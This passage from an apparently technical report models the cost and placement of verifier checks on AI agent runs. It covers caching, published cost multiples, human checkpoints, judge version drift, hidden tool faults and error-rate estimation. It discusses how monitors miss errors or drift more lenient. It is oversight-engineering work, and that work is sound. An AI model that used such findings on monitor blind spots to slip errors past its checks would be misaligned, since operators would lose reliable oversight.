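This is the original cost formula multiplied by 1+η, with v/(1+η) in place of c. The factor 1+η raises the total cost but does not depend on k, so the best interval comes from making the same substitution in the formula for k*. If the cost of a check is purely proportional to k, v is zero and the formula reduces to (1+η)(1−ε)^(−k), which always rises with k, so checking every step is best.

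A single measurement of c can't separate v from η. Suppose an operator checks every ten steps and finds that each check costs as much as four steps. With ε = 3%, the best interval could be anything from one step to ten:

| Fixed cost v | Cost per step read η | Best interval | Cost per finished step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 steps | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 5 steps | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 step | 1.44 |

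In all three cases, the operator's current schedule costs 1.90 per finished step. To find v and η, the operator can run the verifier on segments of several lengths and fit a straight line to the costs. The intercept is v and the slope is η.

### Rereading the whole run

Many verifiers read the whole run at every check. In a run of n steps with a check every k steps, the first check reads k steps and the last reads n, so the average check reads (n+k)/2 and costs v + ηn/2 + ηk/2. Only the last term depends on k. The best even spacing therefore comes from replacing c by

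(v + ηn/2)/(1 + η/2)

When each check rereads the run so far, the numerator grows with the length of the run, so it is better to make fewer checks. It is also better to space them unevenly, with short intervals at the start, when there is little to reread, and longer ones later.

Agents usually reread their own record at every step too, so their steps also become more expensive. Whether c rises during the run then depends on who gets the cached price. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the agent writes 300 tokens per step and the verifier writes 200 per verdict. Output costs five times as much as new input, and cached input a fifth as much. The verifier runs every ten steps on a model with the same prices. These are the resulting values of c:

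| Length of record | No caching | Only the agent's input cached | Both cached | Agent cached, verifier reads only the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.96 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 50,000 tokens | 0.99 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.00 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Without caching, a step and a check read the same record at the same price, so c stays close to 1. Caching makes the agent's steps cheaper, but a verifier usually can't use the agent's cache if it runs on a different model or its prompt begins differently. The check then costs more relative to a step, though its own price hasn't changed. *SWE-VERIFIER* found the same effect in its pricing analysis when the coding agent's own model checked every step. Larger cache discounts raised the relative cost of checking because the unchecked runs benefited more from them.

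When step costs change this much during a run, the run's average step is a better unit for the placement formula. In the example, the average step of a 100-step run costs as much as 12,400 new input tokens. If an uncached verifier rereads everything, v and η are both about 0.08, and 3.95 replaces c. With ε = 3%, the best interval is then ten steps, at a cost of 1.97 average steps per finished step. If the verifier reads only the new steps, the best interval is two steps and the cost falls to 1.19.

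Zhao and colleagues measured how much input an agent saves by reading only what each step needs. On a chain of 64 steps, sending the full history at every step took 7.1 times as much input as sending only what the step needed. The ratio fell to 1.72 after accounting for the price of cached input. On chains of mathematics problems, the ratio was 11 without caching and 3.05 with it. These figures cover only the calls that solve the steps, but a verifier's input would grow in the same way if it reread the history.

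A shorter record can also make a verifier less accurate. Kang and colleagues gave their verifier only the tool calls and their results, without the conversation. In tasks that required a change to a booking, the agent succeeded in 26% of runs when the verifier had the company policy and the conversation. Without the conversation, the agent failed in all 104 runs because the verifier could not tell whether the customer had agreed to the change. An operator who shortens the input to save tokens should therefore measure d and f again.

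### Why published multiples range from 1.07 to 53

Studies usually report the cost of checking as a multiple of the cost without it. If checks don't change the length of the run, this multiple is

1 + share of steps checked × c

With c = 2, checking every step triples the cost of a run, and checking one step in ten raises it by 20%. The published figures differ in both the share of steps checked and the costs they include:

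| Source | What the verifier checks | Cost as a multiple of no checking | Other costs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ro and colleagues | One output | Up to 53.2 (money) | Extra answers and revisions |
| *SWE-VERIFIER*, all steps | Every step | 2.0–4.0 (money) | Alternative actions |
| Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax* | Proposed actions | 2.0–2.8 (tokens) | A planning call and retries |
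| *SWE-VERIFIER*, selected steps | About 3.5% of steps | 1.09–1.13 (money) | Alternative actions, but not the verifier |
| Kang and colleagues | 1.3–1.6 calls per task | 1.07–1.21 (money) | Extra conversation after blocks |

Ro and colleagues compared the cost of checking one output with the cost of producing it, so their multiples are much closer to c than the others. A small model with 8 billion parameters produced the output. One verifier used a model with 70 billion parameters to criticise it, while others sampled several answers and took a vote, or had two models debate. Cost rose up to 53.2 times, on coding tasks, and latency up to 28.9 times, on instruction-following tasks. These are the highest figures across several verifiers and types of task, and they include the work of generating extra answers or rewriting the original as well as giving a verdict. An operator whose agent already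 runs on a large model would see a smaller ratio for the same verifier.

Generating more output did not always improve accuracy. Ro and colleagues tested two ways of using a judge model to combine several sampled answers on tool-use tasks. Accuracy without verification was 65.8%. It fell to 39.7% when the judge wrote a new answer based on the samples, but rose to 71.4% when the judge only selected one of them, which takes a single output token.

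*SWE-VERIFIER* separates the cost of the verdict from the cost of alternative actions. Let I and O be the input and output costs of a run without checks, and q the share of steps checked. At each checked step, the agent proposes m actions and the verifier chooses one. Cached input costs a times as much as new input, the verifier's output costs b times as much as the agent's, and checking shortens the run by a share z. The total is then

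(1−z) × {I[1 + aq(m−1)] + O[1 + q(m−1)] + q(I + bO)} + cost of selecting the steps to check

The researchers illustrate the formula with I = 4O, a = 0.2 and b = 2. With three candidates at every step, the total cost is 2.92 times the original, before any savings from shorter runs. That total is made up of 1.00 for the run itself, 0.72 for the extra candidates and 1.20 for the verifier, so c is 1.20. If the verifier could read the history at the cached price, c would be 0.56.

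Shorter runs recover some of this cost. At these prices, checking every step would pay for itself only if runs became 66% shorter, but the largest reduction in the experiments was 19%. Checking 5% of steps would pay for itself if runs became 9% shorter.

To check selectively, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to score each proposed action and request alternatives only when the score was low. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, the verifier requested alternatives on 3.4% of steps. The share of tasks solved rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the original cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cost was 1.13 times the original.

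Both figures leave out the cost of the small verifier because it ran locally, although it had to read every proposed action. If each reading cost 5% of an agent step, the multiples would be about 1.14 and 1.18. At the illustrative prices, generating three candidates on 3.4% of steps would add about 2.5% to the cost. The measured increase for MiniMax-M2.7 was 9%, although the average number of steps did not change. The increase may have been larger than estimated because the selected steps came late in the run, when the history was long, or because the runs differed by chance.

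A cheap verifier can also make the agent's own work more expensive. In a test on 202 tasks, the small model decided when to ask for alternatives, and either it or the much larger MiniMax-M2.7 chose among them. The agent's own cost was 1.30 times the baseline when the small model chose and 1.08 times when MiniMax-M2.7 chose. MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts cost more, so the total costs were almost equal, at 1.30 and 1.29 times the baseline.

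Sah and colleagues counted calls and tokens for agents that plan, act and verify on customer-service tasks. Calls rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and tokens by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8, so counting calls alone would have underestimated the increase in tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks with a verifier that knew the policy, calls per run rose from 11.6 to 25.0 and tokens from 32,500 to 90,100. The average call used 29% more tokens because the plans and verdicts added text to later prompts.

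These multiples can't be converted to c because they include the planner. Each turn was supposed to use at least three calls instead of one, but total calls much less than tripled, so the runs probably had fewer turns. The researchers counted tokens by reconstructing the prompts from the message history. This leaves out tool descriptions that the server adds, so they treat the totals as a lower bound.

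Some runs use far more tokens than the average. When GLM-4-9B ran airline tasks with planning and verification, the median run used 81,100 tokens, the mean was 130,200, and one run in twenty used at least 355,000. Multiplying the median by the number of runs would therefore give too small a budget.

### Money, delay and rework in the same runs

Kang and colleagues recorded both money and time for 200 runs of each agent, using the same model as agent and verifier:

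| Model | Cost without checks | Cost with checks | Time per task without checks | Time per task with checks | Median wait per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $10.83 | $13.08 | 32.4 s | 45.3 s | 7.9 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $47.07 | $50.26 | 38.7 s | 57.7 s | 11.3 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $18.48 | $19.86 | 67.5 s | 112.3 s | 19.2 s |

Checks raised the cost by 7% to 21% and the time by 40% to 66%. The average task took 13.0 seconds longer with GPT-5.4, 19.1 with Claude and 44.8 with Gemini. Assuming that agents wrote about half of all messages, c measured in money was about 2 for GPT-5.4 and 0.6 for the other two, including the rework after blocks. Measured in time, c was between 3 and 4 for all three. For Gemini, using time instead of money makes c six times larger, which would make the best interval about two and a half times longer when errors are rare.

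Waiting for verdicts accounts for roughly 70% to 80% of the added time, assuming blocked checks took as long as the others. Most of the rest probably comes from the conversation needed after a block. On tasks that required a change, checks added between 1.7 and 3.8 turns to a conversation of about 20. That works out to about four extra turns per block for GPT-5.4 and two for the other models. These averages include both false alarms and justified blocks, where the agent had skipped a required confirmation.

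Rework can cost more than the check itself. Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, which checks the arguments of each tool call with Python code. It needs no model for its verdicts, so its checks cost less to run than those of the language-model verifier. With Claude, however, ToolGuard added $11.69 to the total cost of 200 runs, while the language-model verifier added $3.19. ToolGuard blocked 203 calls on tasks that required a change, compared with 93 for the language-model verifier, and its fixed error messages gave Claude little help in correcting them. ToolGuard also added more to the total cost than the language-model verifier with Gemini, but less with GPT-5.4.

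A smaller verifier can remove most of the delay. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier cut the median wait from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds and the average task to 32.8 seconds, almost the same as without checks. However, the agent solved 52% of tasks in all four attempts with the smaller verifier, compared with 58% with the larger one and 46% without one, so the smaller verifier kept only half of the improvement.

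The agent can also keep working while it waits for a check. In Ro and colleagues' system, later steps start immediately, and the agent discards them if the verifier changes the earlier output. If the verifier leaves the output unchanged with probability u, the expected waste is (1−u) times the work started in the meantime, including both steps and checks. For example, if a check takes as long as three steps and u = 0.8, the agent saves up to three steps of waiting, and the expected waste is 0.6 steps plus any checks on them.

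On three benchmarks, working ahead reduced the average time to a fully checked result by 22%, 31% and 49%. The benefit depends heavily on u. Most verifiers left more than 60% of outputs unchanged on instruction, coding and mathematics tasks, but on tool-use tasks some left only 10% to 13% unchanged. Working ahead is also unsuitable for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

### Checks by people

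Automated checks often create work for people, because someone has to review what they flag. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated citations and found false-alarm rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. In a list of 1,000 citations with 50 fabricated, a reviewer would have to look at 41 sound citations at the lowest rate and 667 at the highest. At two minutes each, that would take about 80 minutes or 22 hours. Most of the language models returned a verdict in 1 to 10 seconds. The cost per item of an automated check should therefore include the share of items it flags multiplied by the cost of a human review.

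When a person supervises the agent directly, a single c is not enough, because a check that finds an error takes much longer than one that does not. Zhou and colleagues use four separate times. Confirming is the time to decide whether the result at a checkpoint is right, and the user spends it at every check. If the result is wrong, the user diagnoses the problem by looking at each step from the last accepted one until the first mistake. The user then corrects the mistake by giving the agent new instructions, and the agent redoes the work from there. If the first mistake is at step j of a segment of k steps, and each kind of time is the same at every step, the error adds

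j × diagnosis time + correction time + (k − j + 1) × redo time

For example, if the agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 10, the user inspects four steps, gives one correction and waits for the agent to redo seven steps. Correction time does not affect where the checks should go, because the user eventually has to correct every mistake.

The researchers' trial with 48 participants covered shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant did two versions of each task, one with scheduled checks and one with a single check at the end. The simulated agents had these fixed accuracies and step times:

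| Task | Steps | Accuracy per step | Time per step | Time saved by scheduled checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 s | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 s | 15.6% |

The researchers took the times for confirming and diagnosing from a pilot study with ten people and updated them during the experiment. Scheduled checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Users spent more time confirming, but diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%.

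The average confirmation was also 38% shorter with scheduled checks, because users only had to consider the most recent steps. The time a human check takes therefore has a fixed part and a part proportional to the number of steps reviewed, so timing people only on complete runs would overestimate how long it takes to check a short segment.

The 13.54% saving is probably too high for real agents with the same error rates. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but at these accuracies about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. In the model, users also always recognise a wrong result and find the first mistake, but in the researchers' earlier sessions with real agents, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

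The study measured elapsed time, and the agent's own work accounted for 78% of it. A supervisor who can do something else in the meantime may care more about the time spent checking and the disruption of being interrupted. The best interval between checks also depends on whether the aim is to save time or money. Suppose a confirmation takes 20 seconds, the supervisor costs $60 an hour, and an agent step takes 3.4 seconds and costs 2 cents, roughly the figures for Claude above. Then c is about 6 in time and 17 in money. With ε = 3% and a fixed confirmation time, the basic formula gives a check about every 11 steps to save time, or every 17 to save money.

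## How far estimates carry over to other tasks and models

An error rate or detection probability from a published study may be wrong for an operator's own runs for three reasons. The study may have covered so few runs that chance distorted the result, its tasks or models may differ from the operator's, or the agent or verifier may have changed since the measurement. Collecting more runs of the same kind reduces only the first problem.

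### How many runs are enough

Estimating an error rate of 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,120 independent steps

Steps from the same run are not independent, because errors tend to follow errors. The required number of steps therefore grows by a factor of

1 + (steps per run − 1) × average correlation between two steps of a run

With 28 steps per run and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.35, so the operator needs about 2,600 steps, or 94 runs. That correlation is plausible, since the two-state chain from the TRAVERSE labels implies about 0.04 for software and 0.08 for computer use. The real values are probably higher, because the chain understates how long the effect of a mistake lasts.

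This calculation applies to the share of all steps that are wrong. An estimate of ε counts at most one first mistake per run, so later errors in the run don't affect it. If the hazard is constant, the precision depends almost entirely on the number of first mistakes, and 100 of them give a margin of about ±20% of the estimate. Measuring a better agent this precisely takes more steps, because 100 first mistakes take about 3,300 steps at risk to observe when ε is 3% and 100,000 when ε is 0.1%.

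Results from repeated attempts at one task also tend to be similar. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave agents the same questions up to 64 times and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. On GAIA it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. At those values, eight attempts at one task give as much information about the agent's average success rate as 2.6 and 1.3 attempts at different tasks, respectively. With a fixed budget, new tasks therefore improve the estimate more than repeats do. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 attempts each.

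Chance also affects benchmarks with hundreds of tasks. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran several coding agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, did not remove the differences. If two agents score two or three points apart on a single pass, chance alone may explain the difference.

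Measurements of verifiers vary in the same way. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a verifier for each task and compared its verdicts with those of the benchmark's official tests, using Cohen's κ and counting missing verdicts as errors. On τ²-bench, κ differed by 0.083 between two runs of the same Claude Code setup, and by 0.040 when both runs included the researchers' extra instructions. Their own system, Veritas, beat the best of seven other agent harnesses (the software around the model) by only 0.03 to 0.08 on the four main benchmarks, so a repeat could change some of the rankings. The official model judge of another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when they gave it the same input twice at temperature zero.

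### Other kinds of work

Differences between kinds of work are much larger than this noise. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the leading models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar pace. Tesla's self-driving software improved far more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

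Under a constant hazard, a horizon 50 times shorter means an error rate 50 times higher per human minute. The best interval between checks is about seven times shorter, because it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate. An operator who used a software error rate for a visual agent would check far too rarely. The factor of 50 is uncertain, because METR had only overall scores for the computer-use benchmarks and assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as in its software suite.

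Later results suggest that this assumption was wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) grouped computer-use tasks by how long a skilled person would need. About 76% of the tasks in the longest group were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those in the shortest group. The paper's explanation is that even quick tasks can be visually demanding and hard to click through. Many agent failures on such tasks have little to do with the length of the work.

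In some domains, task length hardly predicts success. METR considers a horizon meaningful only if doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by at least 0.25 for half or more of the models. Questions about videos did not meet this condition. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspected that long videos contain more irrelevant footage but don't require more steps. However, counting only the relevant footage in another benchmark still showed no clear relationship between length and success for GPT-4o-mini. On freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR still refers readers to this study on its results page for domains outside software.

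A much larger study found an even weaker relationship between task length and success in ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated the answers of 41 models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. About 60% of the answers were usable without edits, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered that share by only 6.6 percentage points.

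| Data | Fall in log-odds of success per doubling | Success on tasks ten times as long, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software suite | 0.6 | 17% |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 40% |
| Steepest job family in Mertens and colleagues | 0.12 | 50% |
| All tasks in Mertens and colleagues | 0.08 | 53% |

In about half of the job families, success did not fall significantly with task length, so an error rate per minute would be meaningless there. On the overall curve, success drops from 60% to 50% only when tasks become about 30 times longer. With a constant hazard, the success rate at that length would be below one in a million. Two features of the study may exaggerate the contrast with METR's data. Models wrote a single answer instead of working through many actions, and the workers estimated the task lengths themselves, which adds noise and flattens the curve.

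Length matters more when the tasks are otherwise alike. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution and compared tasks only within the same family. The average success rate across eight models was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks in a family than on the shortest. An operator extrapolating from short tasks to long ones should therefore measure length in actions rather than minutes and use tasks of the same kind.

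Even then, the error rate per step may change with the length of the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, derives a test for this from repeated attempts. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, the mix of difficulties is the same at all lengths, and attempts are independent. Then the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. In METR's older data, five leading models each succeeded on both of two attempts more often than this rule predicts. One possible reason is that the hazard rises during a task, although the success curves seem to show the opposite. Another is that the time humans take is a loose measure of difficulty, so an agent tends to solve a given task every time or never. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Only experiments that vary the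 length of the same task could settle the question.

Estimates depend on the harness as well as the model. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one harness and 34.9% in another. If runs took 30 steps in both, the constant failure rates per step would be 1.5% and 3.4%. Verifiers depend on the harness even more. With the same underlying model, the seven other harnesses that Zhang and colleagues tested reached κ values from 0.16 to 0.73 on τ²-bench. Claude Code scored highest of the seven on that benchmark but reached only 0.24 on Terminal-Bench, where it often failed to deliver a working verifier. An estimate of ε, d or f therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and kind of task.

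### Updates and hidden faults

Estimates also go out of date. If the horizons of leading models double every 3.6 months, as reported in late 2026, they grow tenfold in a year. Under a constant hazard, ε would fall to a tenth over that year for an operator who always uses the newest model.

Updating a verifier has less predictable effects. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of test proposals, but the difference was small and uncertain on a wider sample. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each one. It could still tell good from bad in code review, so operators have to check a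 new version on their own kind of work.

A shift like Qwen's can change d and f considerably. Suppose a judge rejects every item below a fixed score, with d = 80% and f = 10%, and the scores of both wrong and right items follow normal distributions. If an update raises all scores by a third of a standard deviation, d falls to 69% and f to 5%. Zhang and Yang recommend that operators compare the old and new versions before switching, using about 200 judge calls on a small set of items from their own field. The operator can adjust the threshold if only the average has moved, but has to score past items again if their order has changed, because no threshold will then restore the old verdicts. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is unusable for that task.

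*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates on essay grading and found significant changes in strictness in all of them, with no consistent direction. Agreement, measured with weighted κ, rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer judge is stricter or better.

Providers sometimes change a model without notice, so a fall in scores could mean either that the agent got worse or that the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have labelled. Changes in the agent can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 trials and never attributed it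 to the system being scored. The trials used short texts instead of agent runs. Li uses a sequential test because the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after each new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

A verifier can also get worse because of a fault in a tool it uses, such as a test runner that skips some tests. Anand and Singh model this in their November 2026 paper. The tool switches at random between a healthy and a degraded state, and the operator can't see which state it is in. A warning signal appears more often in the degraded state, and the operator uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the tool is degraded. A cheap check that depends on the tool catches fewer errors when the tool is degraded, while an independent reviewer costs more but is unaffected.

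For example, suppose 10% of items contain an inherited error, and each error that a check misses adds 20 steps. The tool check takes 0.2 steps and catches 90% of errors when the tool is healthy, but only 30% when it is degraded. The reviewer takes 0.6 steps and catches 80% in either case. Including the steps added by missed errors, the tool check averages 0.4 steps per item with a healthy tool and 1.6 with a degraded one, and the reviewer averages 1.0. The operator should switch to the reviewer once the probability of degradation exceeds 50%. If warnings appear on 2% of steps in the healthy state and 30% in the degraded state, and the operator starts with a 5% probability of degradation, one warning raises it to 44% and a second to 92%.

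In simulations with these warning rates, the operator took an average of 5.1 steps to become 90% sure that the tool was degraded. When warnings appeared on 99% of degraded steps, the delay fell to about one step. Adapting the checks did not help when the signal was uninformative or when the same check was best in both states. Anand and Singh chose all the rates themselves, so their results show how to respond to a hidden fault but not how common such faults are.

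### Combining benchmark results with an operator's own data

An operator with several types of task could estimate ε separately for each, but the rarer types would have too few steps. Using one rate for all of them would hide real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each type's own rate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the type has fewer data. If rates vary between types according to a Beta distribution, the estimate for one type is

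ε = (first mistakes + n₀ × average rate)/(steps at risk + n₀)

Here n₀ is the weight of the average, expressed in steps. If s is the standard deviation of the true rates between types, then

n₀ = average rate × (1 − average rate)/s² − 1

With an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, n₀ is about 128. The estimates for three types of task would be as follows:

| Task type | Steps at risk | First mistakes | Own rate | Pooled estimate | Best interval at c = 4 |
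|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 50 | 0 | 0% | 2.2% | 12 steps |
| Occasional | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 4.2% | 8 steps |
| Frequent | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 7 steps |

Without pooling, the operator would never check the rare tasks before the end. To find s, the operator subtracts the variance that chance alone would produce from the observed variance between the types' own rates.

Pooling improves predictions on METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed, on 11 of 12 measures, METR's finding that one slope for all AI models predicts better than separate slopes. Flexible curves helped only when all the AI models shared one. One of their statistical models gives each of the 79 task families its own difficulty, but uses all the families to estimate how widely difficulties vary. Mertens and colleagues found almost the same slope for AI models from 2025 as for those from 2023 and 2024, although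 the newer ones succeeded more often at every task length. An operator could therefore keep the slope from older models and re-estimate only the level. Pooling works badly when one type of task is unlike the rest. For example, moving a visual agent's estimated error rate towards an average from software tasks would make the estimate much too low.

The same formula can combine a benchmark with observations from the operator's own environment, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. They don't specify how much weight to give the benchmark, though the choice can matter a lot. Suppose a benchmark gives an ε of 3%, but the agent makes eight mistakes in its first 100 steps at risk in the new environment. If the true rate were 3%, eight or more mistakes would occur only about 1% of the time.

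| Weight of the benchmark | Estimated ε | Best interval at c = 4 | Extra cost if ε is really 8% | Extra cost if ε is really 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 7.5% | 5 steps | 0% | 10% |
| 100 steps | 5.5% | 7 steps | 3% | 2% |
| 1,000 steps | 3.5% | 9 steps | 12% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 3.0% | 10 steps | 18% | 0% |

The weight given to a benchmark should be capped, because labelling more steps can't reduce the difference between the benchmark and the operator's environment. If error rates typically differ between environments by 1.5 percentage points, the cap should be about 128 steps, even for a benchmark with 10,000 labelled steps.

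Updating an estimate also requires giving older results less weight, or those from an old version of the agent will outweigh those from the new one. One simple method is to multiply the accumulated counts of mistakes and steps by 0.99 before adding each new step, which limits the effective sample to about 100 steps. With a smaller factor, the estimate adjusts faster to changes but is noisier.

### What a wrong estimate costs

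If checks are perfect, a moderately wrong ε costs little. In the example with a true ε of 3% and c = 4, the best interval is ten steps. An operator who starts from a wrong ε will choose a different interval:

| Assumed ε | Chosen interval | Actual cost per step | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 21 steps | 2.26 | 19% |
| 1.5% | 14 steps | 1.97 | 4% |
| 3% | 10 steps | 1.90 | – |
| 6% | 6 steps | 2.00 | 5% |
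| 12% | 4 steps | 2.26 | 19% |

A twofold error in ε adds 4% to 5% to the cost, and a fourfold error adds about 19%. A twofold error in c adds only about 2%. The exact positions of the checks matter even less. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that placed checks at random, and at the best frequency these took only slightly longer than the optimal schedule. But the best frequency varies widely with the agent's accuracy. In their model of a 16-step task, the best plan checks after nearly every step when accuracy is 70% or lower, and only once, at the end, when it is 99%.

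Larger errors in ε raise the cost more when the estimate is too low than when it is too high. If ε falls from 3% to 0.3% and the operator keeps checking every ten steps, the cost per step is 1.44 instead of 1.24, or 17% more than necessary. If ε rises from 0.3% to 3%, perhaps because the operator has switched to a weaker model, and the operator keeps the old interval of 35 steps, the cost per step is 3.24 instead of 1.90, or 70% more. An operator who is unsure of ε should therefore check somewhat more often than would be optimal if the best estimate were correct.

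Forecasts of the total cost are more sensitive to errors in ε. If ε turns out to be 6% instead of 3%, checking every ten steps costs 2.60 per step, 37% over the budgeted 1.90, and even the best interval would cost 2.42.

When checks miss errors, a wrong estimate also affects how many finished tasks contain a mistake. Take the same agent with ε = 3%, a check every ten steps at c = 4 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, working on tasks of 100 steps:

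| True d | Cost per step | Finished tasks that contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.07 | 18% |
| 90% | 2.03 | 32% |
| 80% | 1.95 | 53% |
| 60% | 1.82 | 77% |

An operator who believes that d is 90% when it is really 60% will expect errors in about a third of finished tasks, when more than three quarters will have them. The operator would not notice this from the bill, because a check that misses more errors also triggers fewer rollbacks. In the earlier example of a more lenient judge, d fell from 80% to 69% and f from 10% to 5%. Here, that update would cut the cost by about 8% but raise the share of finished tasks with an error from 53% to 67%.

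Moving the checks does not help much either. If d and f are the same for all segment lengths, the number of accepted segments with an error in a task of n steps is roughly

n × ε × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

The share of finished tasks with an error depends little on the check interval, because longer segments contain more errors but there are fewer of them. With d = 60%, the share is 76% with a check every five steps and 80% with one every 20. The formula also shows that the share is no longer robust to a wrong ε. At d = 80%, raising ε from 3% to 6% increases it from 53% to 82%.

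How many finished tasks still contain errors depends on the share of errors the check misses, which is hard to measure when the detection probability d is high. If a verifier catches 90 of 100 labelled errors, the 95% interval for d runs from about 84% to 96%, so the share it misses could be from 4% to 16%. In this example, 15% to 46% of finished tasks would still contain errors.
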